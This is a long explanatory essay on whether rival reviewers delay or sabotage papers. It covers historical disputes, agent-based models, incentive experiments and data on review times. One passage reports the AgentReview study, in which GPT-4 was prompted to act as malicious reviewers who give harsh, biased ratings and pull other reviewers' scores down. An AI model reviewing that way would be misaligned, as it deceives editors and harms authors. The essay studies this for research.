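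Even now, discovering a reviewer's plagiarism can depend on luck. An editorial, *Egregious Plagiarism* (2017), recounts how an external reviewer for *Annals of Internal Medicine* took the text, tables and figures of a manuscript he had been sent and published them almost verbatim in another journal. The original paper's corresponding author, Michael Dansinger, happened to learn of it and alerted *Annals*, and the reviewer confessed. Anyone can check for copied pages by comparing the two papers, but a reviewer who takes only an idea leaves much less evidence.

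### The French paper on the AIDS virus

Early in 1983, two laboratories were looking for a virus that might cause AIDS. One was led by Robert Gallo at the US National Cancer Institute, the leading researcher on human retroviruses, which copy themselves using both RNA and DNA. He expected the virus to be a close relative of HTLV-I, a leukaemia virus. In January and February, Luc Montagnier's group at the Institut Pasteur in Paris isolated a virus that killed the cells it infected, whereas HTLV-I makes them grow indefinitely. *Science* published the French findings that May, with Françoise Barré-Sinoussi as first author, alongside two papers from Gallo's group that linked HTLV-I to AIDS.

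Gallo was a reviewer of the French paper. *II. Early Attempts to isolate and Grow HIV*, a chapter of a staff report from John Dingell's congressional subcommittee, which had investigated the affair, contains the fullest criticism of how he handled it. According to the chapter, Gallo wrote the paper's abstract himself and revised the text to make the French virus look more closely related to his own. For example, he changed "this virus as well as HTLV isolates" to "this virus, as well as all previous HTLV isolates", which classed the French virus as a member of the HTLV family.

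Gallo did not deny making changes, but told the NIH's Office of Scientific Integrity that what the French had originally written fully supported them. The subcommittee's staff compared drafts of the paper and replied that Gallo had himself written the most important passages he cited in his defence. The Office of Scientific Integrity called his actions "gratuitous, self-serving, and improper". A second federal body, the Office of Research Integrity, judged that they showed a propensity to mislead in favour of his own findings.

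The bodies that made these harsh findings had access to the documents, but no tribunal upheld the findings. The Office of Research Integrity withdrew its wider misconduct case against Gallo in 1993, before an appeals board could hear it. One weakness of the staff report is that, according to *The Gallo Case*, the subcommittee had ceased to exist by January 1995 and its former staff made the report available. The report also reads like a prosecution and covers much more than the review, including the American patent on a blood test for the virus. Money from the test was still at stake in 1994, when *HHA "Investigative Memorandum" Revives Controversy Over AIDS Virus, Royalties*, in The Cancer Letter, reported that the NIH's director had reopened discussion of the royalties with the Institut Pasteur.

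Officials had seen years earlier that the review might matter. In August 1985 Peter Fischinger of the National Cancer Institute asked Gallo for the records of *Science*'s review of the French paper, including input from the editors and the other reviewers. *VIII. HHS Initial Response*, another chapter of the staff report, quotes his memorandum. Because there were other reviewers, Gallo was not the only person who could have questioned the changes.

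Gallo doesn't appear to have delayed the paper, which was in print about four months after the French isolated the virus, a quick turnaround. If he harmed the French group, he did so by blurring what they had found. Science's *Human T-Cell Leukemia Virus Linked to AIDS* (1983), a news story from the same month, covered the American work and then introduced the French group with the words "in addition". Readers could easily have concluded that the French had found another example of Gallo's virus. But Gallo's own two papers might have led to the same headline even if he had never edited the French one, so it is hard to say how much of the confusion his editing caused.

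The staff report also charges that, during the later dispute between the two countries, Gallo and US officials blamed the French for the mistaken association with leukaemia viruses that Gallo himself had written into their paper. A reviewer who changes what a rival appears to have claimed can weaken the rival's case for priority without delaying publication. Even so, the central French finding survived. Gallo told the NIH in 1994 that the 1983 Pasteur paper had already established that this was a new kind of virus.

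There is good evidence that Gallo believed what he wrote into the paper. His laboratory kept trying to grow the virus by methods suited to HTLV-I, and it threw away many cultures from AIDS patients without realising that the virus was killing the cells. He later told *Science* that his group had lost months this way. If he had invented the theory to hold back a rival, he probably would not have let it mislead his own laboratory. But his belief also served his interests, and a reviewer with no theory of his own would have had little reason to rewrite the abstract.

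The two sides also disagreed about who taught whom to grow the virus. Gallo said that he had advised Jean-Claude Chermann, of the Paris group, to add blood cells from umbilical cords to keep the culture alive. Chermann agreed that Gallo had suggested cord blood but said that the French had been adding fresh cells for weeks by then. Montagnier denied that the idea had come from Gallo. Settling who deserved credit for the technique would not establish whether Gallo reviewed the French paper fairly.

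### The interleukin-1 sequence

Interleukin-1 is a protein that helps regulate the immune system. In the early 1980s several companies were racing to find the gene for it, because whoever held the patent might own a valuable drug. In 1984 one of them, Cistron Biotechnology of New Jersey, submitted a paper to *Nature* that contained the gene's sequence. By Cistron's account, *Nature* asked Steven Gillis to review it. Gillis was head of research at Immunex, a Seattle company that was also looking for the gene.

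Immunex later obtained a patent on the gene, and Cistron accused it of using the sequence from the manuscript. The Seattle Times' *Immunex Case Could Shake Up Peer-Review Process* (1996) reconstructed the argument from both companies' court filings. Cistron's scientists had made seven errors in recording the sequence, and all seven appeared in the one Immunex gave the US Patent Office. A match alone would not show copying, because two laboratories that read the same gene correctly will record the same sequence. But they are very unlikely to make the same seven errors, and scientists on both sides accepted that chance was an improbable explanation.

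Immunex acknowledged that Cistron's sequence was in its application and blamed a clerical error. Such an error could explain how the sequence got from the company's files into the wrong document, but not why Immunex still had it on file. Immunex also denied misappropriating anything. It suggested in its filings that it would argue that the rules of peer review were too ambiguous to oblige a reviewer to keep a manuscript secret. It added that Cistron had given up any protection by sending the paper out for review and by showing the sequence on a screen for several seconds at scientific conferences. Immunex also said that its discovery was different from Cistron's.

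The point about the conferences matters because the shared errors show where the sequence came from but not how it reached Immunex. Copying hundreds of letters by hand in a few seconds would have been very difficult, though a photograph would have been enough. A reviewer's copy of the manuscript is the simpler explanation, and a jury would have had to examine it because the claim that Immunex misused peer review depended on it.

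Each company had a patent claiming the gene. Five researchers had filed for the one that Cistron licensed in May 1984, and BioWorld reports that the Patent Office issued it in 1988, four years before Immunex's. The companies sued each other on 28 September 1993, Cistron in New Jersey and Immunex in Seattle. *The Interleukin 1 Genes*, a page on the website of Thomas Hopp, who led Immunex's team, acknowledges that Cistron filed first, but stresses that his group cloned two separate genes for interleukin-1 and found a new mechanism by which cells release the protein.

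In January 1996 a federal court refused to dismiss Cistron's claim that Immunex had stolen trade secrets, according to BioCentury's *Cistron, Immunex cancer news* (1996). The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial but did not establish that it was true. BioCentury's *Cistron, Immunex supply/service news* (1996) reports that in April the court dismissed Cistron's racketeering claims, its fraud claim against Immunex's founders and its request to have its scientists named as co-inventors on the Immunex patent. The court also allowed Immunex to pursue a counterclaim for unfair competition. The companies settled later that year, before a jury heard the case.

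Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Gillis had passed on the sequence or whether a reviewer has a legal duty of confidentiality. Lawyers told *The Seattle Times* that the question of confidentiality had never reached a court before. Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of *The Journal of the American Medical Association*, thought that peer review would be in serious trouble if a court allowed reviewers to take what they read. Stephen Bent, a patent attorney who had Immunex as a client in other matters, said that people might become very reluctant to review papers if Cistron won.

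Cistron's central complaint was theft, for which it sought $100 million in compensation. The public accounts of the case do not cover how long Gillis took to write his report or whether he advised *Nature* to reject the paper. The errors are strong evidence that a competitor used another company's unpublished work, but they are no evidence that he slowed its publication.

### The stem-cell researchers' letter

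None of these three complaints shows that a rival delayed a paper, which is the accusation scientists make most often. Fourteen stem-cell researchers seemed to make it in summer 2009, in a letter to the editors of journals in their field. They included Austin Smith of Cambridge, who had organised the conference that led to the letter, and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto.

In *Open letter to Senior Editors of peer-review journals*, Smith, Barrandon and colleagues complained that flawed or minor papers often received too much attention, while journals might delay or reject truly original ones. They wrote that all the signatories had benefited from good reviews but had also "on occasion experienced unreasonable or obstructive reviews". The letter is milder than its reputation and does not mention rivals. The signatories asked journals to publish the reviews, the authors' responses and the editors'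 correspondence alongside each accepted paper, while keeping the reviewers anonymous, as *The EMBO Journal* had recently begun to do.

In February 2010, Smith and another British stem-cell researcher, Robin Lovell-Badge, made the accusation against competitors when they spoke to the BBC. Smith said that reviewers held papers up for months by asking for experiments that were not fair or relevant. In *Peer reviewers accused of nepotism*, Dacey quotes him explaining their motive, which was that a paper in *Nature* or *Cell* could bring in the next grant, perhaps half a million pounds. According to the Progress Educational Trust, Lovell-Badge, who had not signed the letter, said that more and more reviewers were demanding unnecessary experiments simply to get their own work out first, and that a self-important clique was deciding what the field could publish.

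News reports then attributed the stronger charge to all fourteen signatories. Dacey described the letter as accusing reviewers of stalling results so that they or their associates could publish first. Some of the other signatories may well have agreed, but they had not written that in the letter.

Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, called the idea of a privileged clique "utterly false". He said his journals had used about 400 reviewers in stem-cell and developmental biology the previous year and constantly recruited new ones. That is a fair answer to the claim that a handful of people controlled the field, although the editors could still have relied on the same few for the most important papers. It does not answer the claim about delay, because a journal with 400 reviewers can still send a paper to a laboratory that is about to finish the same experiment.

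*Science* responded more to the proposal than to the accusation. Akst reports in *Peer review trickery?* that its executive editor, Monica Bradford, said the journal had "not been convinced to switch" to open reviews. Neither editor had a specific accusation to investigate, because neither the letter nor the published interviews identified a delayed paper, a reviewer or a date. The researchers may have had good reason to omit these details, since a wrong guess about an anonymous reviewer would have harmed an innocent colleague.

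Their evidence was therefore personal experience. This is worth something when many senior researchers report it, but it is not enough to distinguish a rival from an ordinary demanding reviewer. After three years of work on a paper, an author will probably find any request for another six months of experiments unreasonable. Lovell-Badge himself offered another explanation for some disappointing decisions, saying that leading journals favoured fashionable papers because these would attract citations and raise the journals' impact factors. An original paper could therefore lose out even if nobody working on the same problem had read it.

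Published reviews would have supplied some of the missing evidence, but only for accepted papers. Wager made this point in *Liz Wager on stem cell scientists’ criticisms of peer review* as chair of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals. She also noted that readers cannot judge whether an anonymous reviewer had a competing interest, and doubted that anyone outside the field could tell a reasonable request from an obstructive one.

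### Unequal speed without a known rival

Authors may suspect a rival when another paper overtakes theirs. In 2012 two groups independently showed that biologists could program Cas9, a bacterial enzyme, to cut DNA where they chose. Cas9 is part of CRISPR, an immune system bacteria use against viruses, and the discovery became the basis of a widely used gene-editing method. Virginijus Šikšnys led one group, based in Vilnius. Jennifer Doudna of Berkeley and Emmanuelle Charpentier, then in Sweden, led the other.

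| Step (2012) | Šikšnys | Doudna and Charpentier |
|---|---|---|
| First submission | 6 April, to *Cell* | 8 June, to *Science* |
| Submission to the journal that published it | 21 May, to *PNAS* | 8 June, to *Science* |
| Publication online | 4 September | 28 June |
| Days from first submission to publication | 151 | 20 |

Šikšnys thus submitted his paper two months before his competitors but published it more than two months after theirs. *Science* accepted the Doudna and Charpentier paper in twelve days, according to the dates printed in it (Jinek et al., 2012). ScienceInsider's *With prestigious prize, an overshadowed CRISPR researcher wins the spotlight* (2018) reports that *Cell* and *Cell Reports* rejected Šikšnys's paper, which then moved slowly through editing at *PNAS*. If *PNAS* had worked as fast as *Science*, his paper would have appeared on about 10 June, while the rival manuscript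 was still under review.

*Cell* was the first journal to refuse the paper, and it did so after six days without sending it out for review, so a rival reviewer cannot have been responsible. Its editors made the decision alone, and editors who read many submissions a week will sometimes misjudge one. Nobody has published evidence that anyone with a competing interest handled the paper at *Cell Reports* or *PNAS*. When ScienceInsider asked Šikšnys why the journals had taken so long to see the paper's value, he said that was a question for the editors and that he had not asked them.

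The later publication date also may not fully explain why Šikšnys is less famous than Doudna and Charpentier. In *Cas9–crRNA ribonucleoprotein complex mediates specific DNA cleavage for adaptive immunity in bacteria*, Gasiunas, Barrangou and colleagues (2012) showed that Cas9 cuts where a guiding strand of RNA directs it, and predicted that researchers would engineer such enzymes to cut chosen targets. Jinek et al. also showed that the two pieces of RNA in the natural system could be joined into one, which made the tool simpler to use. Šikšnys shared the 2018 Kavli Prize with Doudna and Charpentier, but only they received the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Earlier publication might have changed that, or the Nobel committee might have valued the single guide enough to make the same choice.

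Competing interests can also affect later histories of the discovery. In 2016 *Cell* published an account by Eric Lander, director of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts. MIT Technology Review's *A Scientist's Contested History of CRISPR* (2016) pointed out that neither Lander nor the journal had told readers about the Broad's patent dispute with Berkeley over CRISPR. Critics complained that the account played up the work of the Broad's Feng Zhang and played down Doudna's. The patent dispute also gave the Broad something to gain from drawing attention to anyone who had anticipated Berkeley, including Šikšnys. The printed papers still confirm when each result appeared.

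### A rival reviewer and an accepted paper

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues submitted a paper on generative adversarial networks to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their method trains two neural networks against each other. One produces artificial examples, such as images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had published on competing networks in the early 1990s and regarded his own methods as important forerunners.

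Goodfellow has said publicly that Schmidhuber was one of the paper's reviewers. The conference publishes its reviews without names, so they do not identify him. If Goodfellow is right, Schmidhuber had a clear competing interest, because the more original the new method seemed, the less credit he could expect for his earlier work. The conference accepted the paper that year, and it became one of the most cited in the field. The organisers could have overruled Schmidhuber, so the acceptance does not show what he recommended. He and Goodfellow later argued in public about who deserved credit for the idea, and by then anyone could read the paper.

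## Models and experiments on reviewers who compete with authors

In a real dispute, nobody can find out how a rival would have judged the paper with nothing at stake. Researchers can get closer to an answer with a model or laboratory game, where they can remove the competing interest and see whether the judgments change.

### Why one low score can be enough

Suppose four papers compete for two places at a small workshop. Three reviewers score each paper out of 10, and the two papers with the highest mean scores are accepted. One reviewer wrote Paper C, and the organisers have asked her to score Paper B.

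| Paper | Honest scores | Honest mean | Mean if she gives B a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| B (the rival's) | 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 6.33 |
| C (her own) | 6.4, 6.9, 7.1 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| D | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With honest scores, A and B get in. If she gives B a 5 instead of a 7, her own paper takes the second place. Any score below 6.4 would be enough, and an organiser who saw a 6.3 beside two 7s would have no reason to suspect anything. Her best target is the paper just above her own. To keep Paper A out, she would have to give it less than 4.4 when two other people had given it an 8, and marking down Paper D would gain her nothing.

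Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that when papers are ranked by mean score, a reviewer who cares only about her own paper should give everything she reviews the lowest possible score. This can never hurt her paper and may help it, whatever its quality, and she doesn't need to know which paper is its closest rival. The problem arises wherever competitors for a prize also decide who wins it. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, mention course grades, financial aid and conference awards. Some procedures are strategyproof, meaning that no reviewer can help their own paper by misreporting scores, but simple averaging is not.

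Marking down rival papers gains a reviewer almost nothing at a large conference. Suppose 10,000 papers compete for 2,500 places and each reviewer scores five. Even if a reviewer could get all five rejected, the papers ranked below them would move up by only five places, so she would benefit only if her own paper was among the first five below the line. If her paper is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking, the chance of that is one in 2,000. In practice it would be nearer one in 8,000, because only about a quarter of the papers she reviews would have been accepted anyway. Reviewers would be back in a small contest if the organisers divided the papers into batches and told someone to accept three out of every ten, but a reviewer could gain only if her own paper happened to be in the same batch as the ones she scored.

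A reviewer at such a conference who gets a particular paper rejected therefore probably has another motive, such as a paper of her own that reports the same finding. The rejection makes her rival wait until the next deadline, which gives her time to publish first whether the conference receives four papers or 10,000.

### Thurner and Hanel's selfish referees

Thurner and Hanel (2010), in *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists*, used an agent-based model to study what would happen to a whole field if some of its referees were routinely selfish. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals follow simple fixed rules.

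Each of their 1,000 simulated scientists has a fixed ability, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The quality of a scientist's papers varies around that ability with a standard deviation of 5. Every paper goes to two other scientists picked at random, who each recommend acceptance or rejection. If they agree, their verdict stands, and if they disagree, the paper has an even chance. Thurner and Hanel ran the simulation for 500 rounds with three types of referee:

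- A correct referee accepts a paper if it is at least as good as the average of those recently accepted.
- A random referee, whom they also call "stupid", cannot judge quality and decides by chance.
- A rational referee rejects any paper better than his own ability and accepts weaker ones, as long as their quality is at least 90.

They also described altruists, who accept every paper, and misanthropists, who reject every paper. They left both out of the simulation because such referees change how many papers are accepted but not which ones.

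When every referee was correct, the average quality of accepted papers rose above 120, about two standard deviations better than the average submission. When 10 percent of referees were rational, average quality fell by about 10 points. Selection for quality disappeared once more than 70 percent were rational, and practically disappeared when the three types were equally common.

Even a few selfish, or "rational", referees do a lot of damage, mainly by letting in average papers. Because chance settles disagreements, a paper's probability of acceptance equals the share of referees who would recommend it. Suppose again that a tenth of the referees are rational. A paper better than anyone's own work loses their votes but still has a 90 percent chance of acceptance. The correct referees would never accept a paper of average quality, 100, but half of the rational ones have an ability above 100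 and would accept it, so it has a 5 percent chance. There are far more average papers than outstanding ones, and enough of them get in to lower the average quality of accepted papers. The correct referees then lower their standards too, because they judge new papers against recently accepted ones.

The fall in quality comes mostly from weak papers that selfish referees accept. A misanthropist would block even more good papers than a rational referee does, but according to Thurner and Hanel he would leave the average unchanged. The average quality of published papers is therefore a poor measure of obstruction. It is also a poor guide to motive, because in the simulation a 10 percent share of random referees lowered it about as much as a 10 percent share of rational ones.

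Thurner and Hanel also simulated a remedy in which the journal asked for papers one standard deviation better than the recent average. Only the correct referees complied, so they accepted fewer papers, which gave the rational referees more weight, and quality fell. In another run, a tenth of the scientists were friends who accepted one another's papers regardless of merit. Average quality dropped from about 122 to 117 even with no rational referees, and the friends were about twice as likely as outsiders to get a paper accepted.

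Thurner and Hanel's model shows what would happen if rational referees were this common, but they said that somebody would have to find out how common such referees really are. They also assumed that these referees reject work better than their own, and later writers have sometimes treated that assumption as a finding. *The Impact Market to Save Conference Peer Review* (2025), for example, credits the pair with "demonstrating" that reviewers have an incentive to reject excellent papers.

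The rule is also a crude model of rivalry. Simulated papers have no subject, so a rational referee objects to any paper whose quality exceeds his own ability, even one that in real life would be on a topic he has never worked on. Rejected papers disappear from the model, though real authors would send them to another journal. The comparison with a field of correct referees is also demanding, because their standard keeps rising until only the best few percent of papers pass.

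A reviewer may also favour rejection when the author is not a rival. *The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science* (2016) models reviewers who choose between a careful review, which takes effort, and a careless one, which takes none. A reviewer who recommends a bad paper may look foolish once it appears, but one who rejects a good paper is safe unless the other reviewers persuade the editor to publish it, because otherwise nobody learns how good it was. Rejection is therefore the safer choice for a reviewer who has not read the paper properly, and the author can't easily tell that reviewer from a competitor.

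### The Art Exhibition Game

Testing whether people behave like rational referees requires changing only their incentives. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016) ran such a test in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, using pictures instead of papers. Balietti described the design in The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*. The 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice. In every round they also reviewed three images by other people, with both creators and reviewers anonymous, and scored them from 0 to 10. Images with high scores went on display and earned their creators money.

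The researchers paid participants in one of two ways. Some earned a fixed sum for each of their images that was displayed, so they lost nothing when someone else succeeded. For the others, the successful artists in an exhibition split a fixed amount. If an exhibition had 12 dollars to give out, for example, four artists would get 3 dollars each, but three would get 4. These participants could therefore earn more by keeping a rival's picture out of the exhibition.

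According to Balietti, a consistent number of reviewers deliberately marked down people who had chosen the same exhibition as they had. This is the most informative result. Competition might have made everyone harsher, through stress or because they took the game more seriously, but that would not explain why reviewers singled out the people whose success would cost them money. Reviewers in the competitive version also agreed with one another less, as one would expect if some scores reflected the reviewer's interests more than the picture.

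The researchers recruited 620 outsiders online to test whether the harsher reviewing had kept out bad art. Based on their 23,627 ratings, competition had not raised the average quality of the displayed images. RealKM's *Brain power* (2016) reports that competition increased rejections by 20 percent and that the additional rejections included both good and bad images. Balietti told Times Higher Education that game-playing had most likely penalised good work. One benefit of competition was that the images became more varied and innovative.

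The experiment is good evidence that some people will mark down a competitor when they stand to gain and nobody can identify them, but it is weaker evidence about scientists. A drawing has no correct score, so a participant could give a rival's drawing a 3 without claiming that anything was wrong with it. A reviewer who rejects a proof normally has to say where the mistake is, and an editor or another reviewer can check. The participants were also competing for shares of a small reward, which is closer to the workshop example than to a race between two laboratories for the same discovery.

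Balietti and colleagues suggested that their results could explain why many ground-breaking studies end up in lesser journals, which is a much broader claim than their game can support. Balietti noted that three leading medical journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited articles in their field, but those rejections could just as well have come from caution, carelessness or the difficulty of recognising something new.

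Selection standards can stay high even when rewards are steeper. *Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) used a larger online version of the game to compare two markets with three exhibitions each. In one, the exhibitions offered identical prizes. In the other, the top exhibition gave a single large prize, the middle one two medium prizes and the bottom one four small prizes. The top exhibition in the tiered market attracted many submissions and kept its standards high, even though the people choosing the winners were competing for the same prizes. However, producers' earnings became more unequal, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to give up, although they were no less skilled.

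### Detecting strategic rankings

Balietti and colleagues could spot unfair scores by comparing them with scores from people who had no reason to cheat. A careful manipulator can defeat that method by raising some scores to offset the ones he lowers. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh therefore looked for a test that works even when every reviewer hands in the same set of marks, as when reviewers rank papers from best to worst.

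Rankings make cheating harder because nobody can put every paper last. A reviewer has to decide which ones to sacrifice, and the right choice depends on where her own paper stands. An honest reviewer's ranking, by contrast, should have nothing to do with her own paper. Stelmakh and colleagues built their test on this difference. For each reviewer it calculates

gain = (final position of her own paper) − (average position it would have had if she had ranked her assigned papers at random)

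and adds up the results for all reviewers. Position 1 is best, so a negative total means that reviewers' rankings tended to help their own papers. But an honest ranking can also help its author by luck. To allow for this, the researchers pretend that the reviewers wrote different papers, reshuffling the authors many times without ever letting anyone review "their own" work, and recalculate the total each time. If the reviewers were honest, the true total should look much like the reshuffled ones. If it is lower than about 95 percent of them, the test raises an alarm. Stelmakh and colleagues proved that false alarms then occur at most 5 percent of the time, provided that two assumptions hold.

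The researchers needed dishonest rankings to test their method. They expected many students to behave honestly in real coursework, so they invented a game and told players to manipulate it. Fifty-five students in a graduate artificial intelligence course at Carnegie Mellon University took part. Each played one of 20 contestants with values from 1 to 20, knew their own value and those of four others, and had to rank those four. A points system combined everyone's rankings into a final order. The students played four rounds against honest bots, with feedback after each round, and then played a fifth round against one another.

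In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which on average gains nothing. They soon learned a better method, which the researchers call "distance". It ranks contestants by how far their values are from the student's own, with the furthest first. A student with a value of 10 would rank contestants worth 16, 12, 7 and 2 in the order 2, 16, 7, 12. The contestant worth 12 comes last for the same reason that the reviewer at the workshop marked down Paper B.

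The researchers then drew 1,000 groups of 20 from the 55 students and ran the test on each group, with and without a set of impartial rankings. For the impartial rankings, they used the true order of the contestants' values.

| Round | Opponents | Students using "distance" | Detected with impartial rankings | Detected without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest bots | 37% | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | Honest bots | 53% | 57% | 2% |
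| 3 | Honest bots | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | Honest bots | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | Other students | 78% | 9% | 8% |

With impartial rankings, the test caught the fourth-round players every time. Without them it did poorly, because it is designed to detect successful manipulation, and success was measured against the rankings of other players who were also cheating. In the fifth round, neither version did much better than the 5 percent that false alarms alone could produce. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute this to an unlucky assignment of contestants to players. When they simulated 1,000 other assignments with the same mix of strategies, the version with impartial rankings performed much better. But a journal has no true order of its papers to consult, so it would have to get impartial rankings from a second set of reviewers with no papers of their own. A journal that could find such reviewers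 might prefer to use them from the start.

Because the researchers told the students to cheat, the experiment does not measure how often reviewers cheat. The test also cannot identify individual cheaters, since it pools all the reviewers and shows only whether the group as a whole appears to have gained.

The test's two assumptions are less realistic in science than in a classroom. The first is random assignment of papers, but journal editors choose reviewers for their expertise. The second is that a reviewer's honest errors are unrelated to her own paper. That is reasonable for homework, but a scientist's papers and opinions come from the same convictions. If she believes that proteins of a certain family work in pairs, she will argue this in her papers and sincerely rank opposing papers low. The test could then flag her even if she never considered her own paper's chances.

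### Mahoney's reviewers and their own theories

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the American psychologist Michael Mahoney asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure. Some reviewers read results that supported their theoretical outlook, some read results that contradicted it, and others received mixed results or none. The reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their view. They also agreed poorly with one another.

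The procedure was identical, so the quality of the experiment cannot account for the difference. The reviewers do have a partial defense. Someone with good reasons to believe a theory should want more evidence before giving it up, just as a doctor would repeat a blood test that contradicted everything else she knew about a patient. But this justifies only doubting the conclusion, not rating the same method as worse whenever it gives an unwelcome answer. A journal that let its reviewers do that would mostly print results they already believed.

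Thurner and Hanel cite the study as experimental confirmation of this bias but leave the bias out of their model. It probably matters at least as much as selfishness in the disputes in learned societies. If Kronecker delayed Cantor's paper, he behaved more like one of Mahoney's reviewers than like a "rational" referee who fears better work. A strategyproof procedure removes the reward for a dishonest score, so it has no effect on a reviewer who was not seeking that reward.

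The study was small, with an average of fewer than 20 reviewers for each version of the results, and it covered one branch of psychology in the 1970s. Its strength is that the participants were real reviewers doing their usual job, unlike those in the art game and the ranking game.

### Simulated reviewers

Real reviewers are hard to recruit and their reports are confidential, so some researchers simulate reviewers with language models. In *AGENTREVIEW*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play the reviewers, authors and area chairs of a machine-learning conference. Area chairs are the senior scientists who weigh the reviews and decide which papers to accept. The simulation used 523 real papers submitted between 2020 and 2023 to ICLR, a leading conference in the field. Three simulated reviewers rated each paper from 1 to 10, read the authors' reply, discussed the paper and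 revised their ratings.

The researchers then replaced ordinary reviewers with "malicious" ones. With three of these, the average rating fell from 5.11 to 3.35. Lack of novelty made up 10.4 percent of malicious reviewers' reasons for rejection, compared with 3.7 percent for benign reviewers. Jin and colleagues link the low ratings to competition, in which reviewers see good papers as threats to their own.

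Their instructions to the model do not support that reading. The prompt for a malicious reviewer asks for a harsh style, a negative bias and a tendency to reject papers. It mentions no competing paper and gives the reviewer nothing to gain. The low ratings therefore show mainly that GPT-4 followed its instructions, and the rise in complaints about novelty shows what it produces when asked to be hostile. Human rivals may well use the same complaint, which is vague and hard to disprove, but the simulation is not evidence that they do.

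When one malicious reviewer joined two ordinary ones, the ordinary pair lowered their average rating during the discussion from 5.07 to 4.93, although they had not been instructed to do so. Three ordinary reviewers together raised theirs slightly. If people behaved the same way, a rival could lower other reviewers' scores as well as submitting a low one. But language models may give way in a discussion more or less readily than scientists do. Jin and colleagues checked 100 papers and found that the model often raised the same points as the human reviewers, which suggests that its reports resemble real ones. They did not compare its decisions with the conference's, and no comparison of texts could show that it has a scientist's motives.

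### What the games leave out

Participants in the art game did not know whose picture they were scoring, and their scores would not affect their reputations. A journal reviewer is anonymous to the authors but not to the editor, who may remember an unfair report. Reputation can change behaviour a good deal. *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy* describes a game in which seven to ten members of a single laboratory, from students to principal investigators, repeatedly reviewed one another's work. According to *The peer review game*, a later article about a model of scientists under pressure, they cooperated significantly more when everyone could see how each reviewer behaved. Colleagues who share a laboratory have unusually strong reasons to be considerate, so the effect may be smaller among strangers. Familiarity can also lead to favours, like those in Thurner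 and Hanel's group of friends.

In both the art game and the ranking game, a formula determined the result from the reviews. But a journal editor can ignore a report that seems unfair, as Arnold Relman did in 1979 when he went ahead with the anorexia paper against Philip Felig's advice. Only field data can show how often editors do this. An editor can also make things worse by choosing the rival as a reviewer or by having a competing interest of her own.

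The games were also short, whereas two laboratories may compete for twenty years and review each other's papers and grant applications many times. A long rivalry gives a reviewer more to gain from holding the other laboratory back, because a lost grant can decide who is still competing five years later. It also gives the rival many chances to retaliate. Nobody can tell from a few rounds which effect would be stronger.

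The most serious omission in these studies is how long reviewers take. In Thurner and Hanel's model, all referees reply in the same round in which they receive a paper. Balietti and colleagues measured scores and rejections, and Stelmakh and colleagues measured positions in a ranking. In a race for priority, the date of publication may matter more than the verdict. A reviewer who scored a rival's paper honestly but sent in the report ten weeks late would have counted as fair in all of these studies.

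## How often rival interest delays papers, and what delay costs

Delay is much easier to measure from published records than rivalry is. Many journals print the dates they received and accepted each article, so anyone can work out how long acceptance took. Very few name the reviewers, and no journal could list the unfinished papers its reviewers are working on. Researchers have therefore mostly studied relationships that are on record, such as shared papers and shared employers, or asked authors what they think delayed them.

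### Ordinary waits

A reviewer who takes an extra ten weeks stands out only if most reviews are quick. Nguyen, Haddaway and colleagues (2015), in *How Long Is Too Long in Contemporary Peer Review?*, asked conservation biologists how long they usually waited between submitting a paper and getting a first decision after review. They sent 6,547 invitations and received 637 replies. People with a grievance about a slow journal may have been keener to answer than the nine in ten who did not. These are the waits they reported, in weeks:

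| | Median answer | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest review they had experienced | 4 | 3 to 6 |
| Typical review | 10 | 7 to 12 |
| Slowest review they had experienced | 24 | 16 to 40 |
| Review time they considered best | 6 | 4 to 8 |

The article's text gives an average typical wait of 14.4 weeks. That is hard to reconcile with a table in which three-quarters of the answers are 12 weeks or less, so the median is the safer figure. The results section also gives the number of replies as 673, not 637. PLOS ONE republished the article that September because it had first uploaded the wrong version, and the revised abstract in the notice, *Correction* (2015), gives 637.

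Normal waits vary widely between fields and journals. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier survey of more than 4,000 researchers, in which 15 percent of those in the physical sciences and chemistry said their last review had taken more than six months, compared with 59 percent in the humanities, social sciences and economics. *When peer review drags on* (Felisi, Vecchio and Odone, 2026) cites a study of 57 health policy journals whose median times from submission to publication ranged from 35 to 353 days. An author used to the fastest of these journals could easily mistake a normal wait at the slowest for deliberate delay.

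Felisi's first paper, on cervical cancer screening in northern Uganda, waited 380 days at a journal without being assigned to an editor. Reviewers cannot have caused the delay, because a paper without an editor has no reviewers.

Waits vary so much that delays by a few obstructive reviewers would not be noticeable in the average. Suppose one paper in fifty goes to a rival who holds it for ten extra weeks. Each delay is a serious loss for the paper's authors, but together these delays raise the average wait for all papers by only 1.4 days. Researchers could detect the rivals' effect only if they knew which papers the rivals had reviewed.

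### Faster handling for former co-authors

Friends are easier to identify than rivals because they publish together. In *Quantifying the effect of editor–author relations on manuscript handling times*, Sarigöl, Garcia and colleagues (2017) examined 82,742 articles in PLOS ONE, a journal that names the editor who handled each article. They traced who had written papers together in the journal from 2007 to 2015 and found 1,067 articles whose editor had previously published there with at least one of the authors.

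When the researchers shuffled the editors at random, such pairings were 27 times less common. Much of the difference could be because editors handle papers in their own specialty, where their collaborators also work. But PLOS ONE's rules counted a joint publication within the past five years as a competing interest, and in more than 95 percent of the pairings the joint publication fell within that period.

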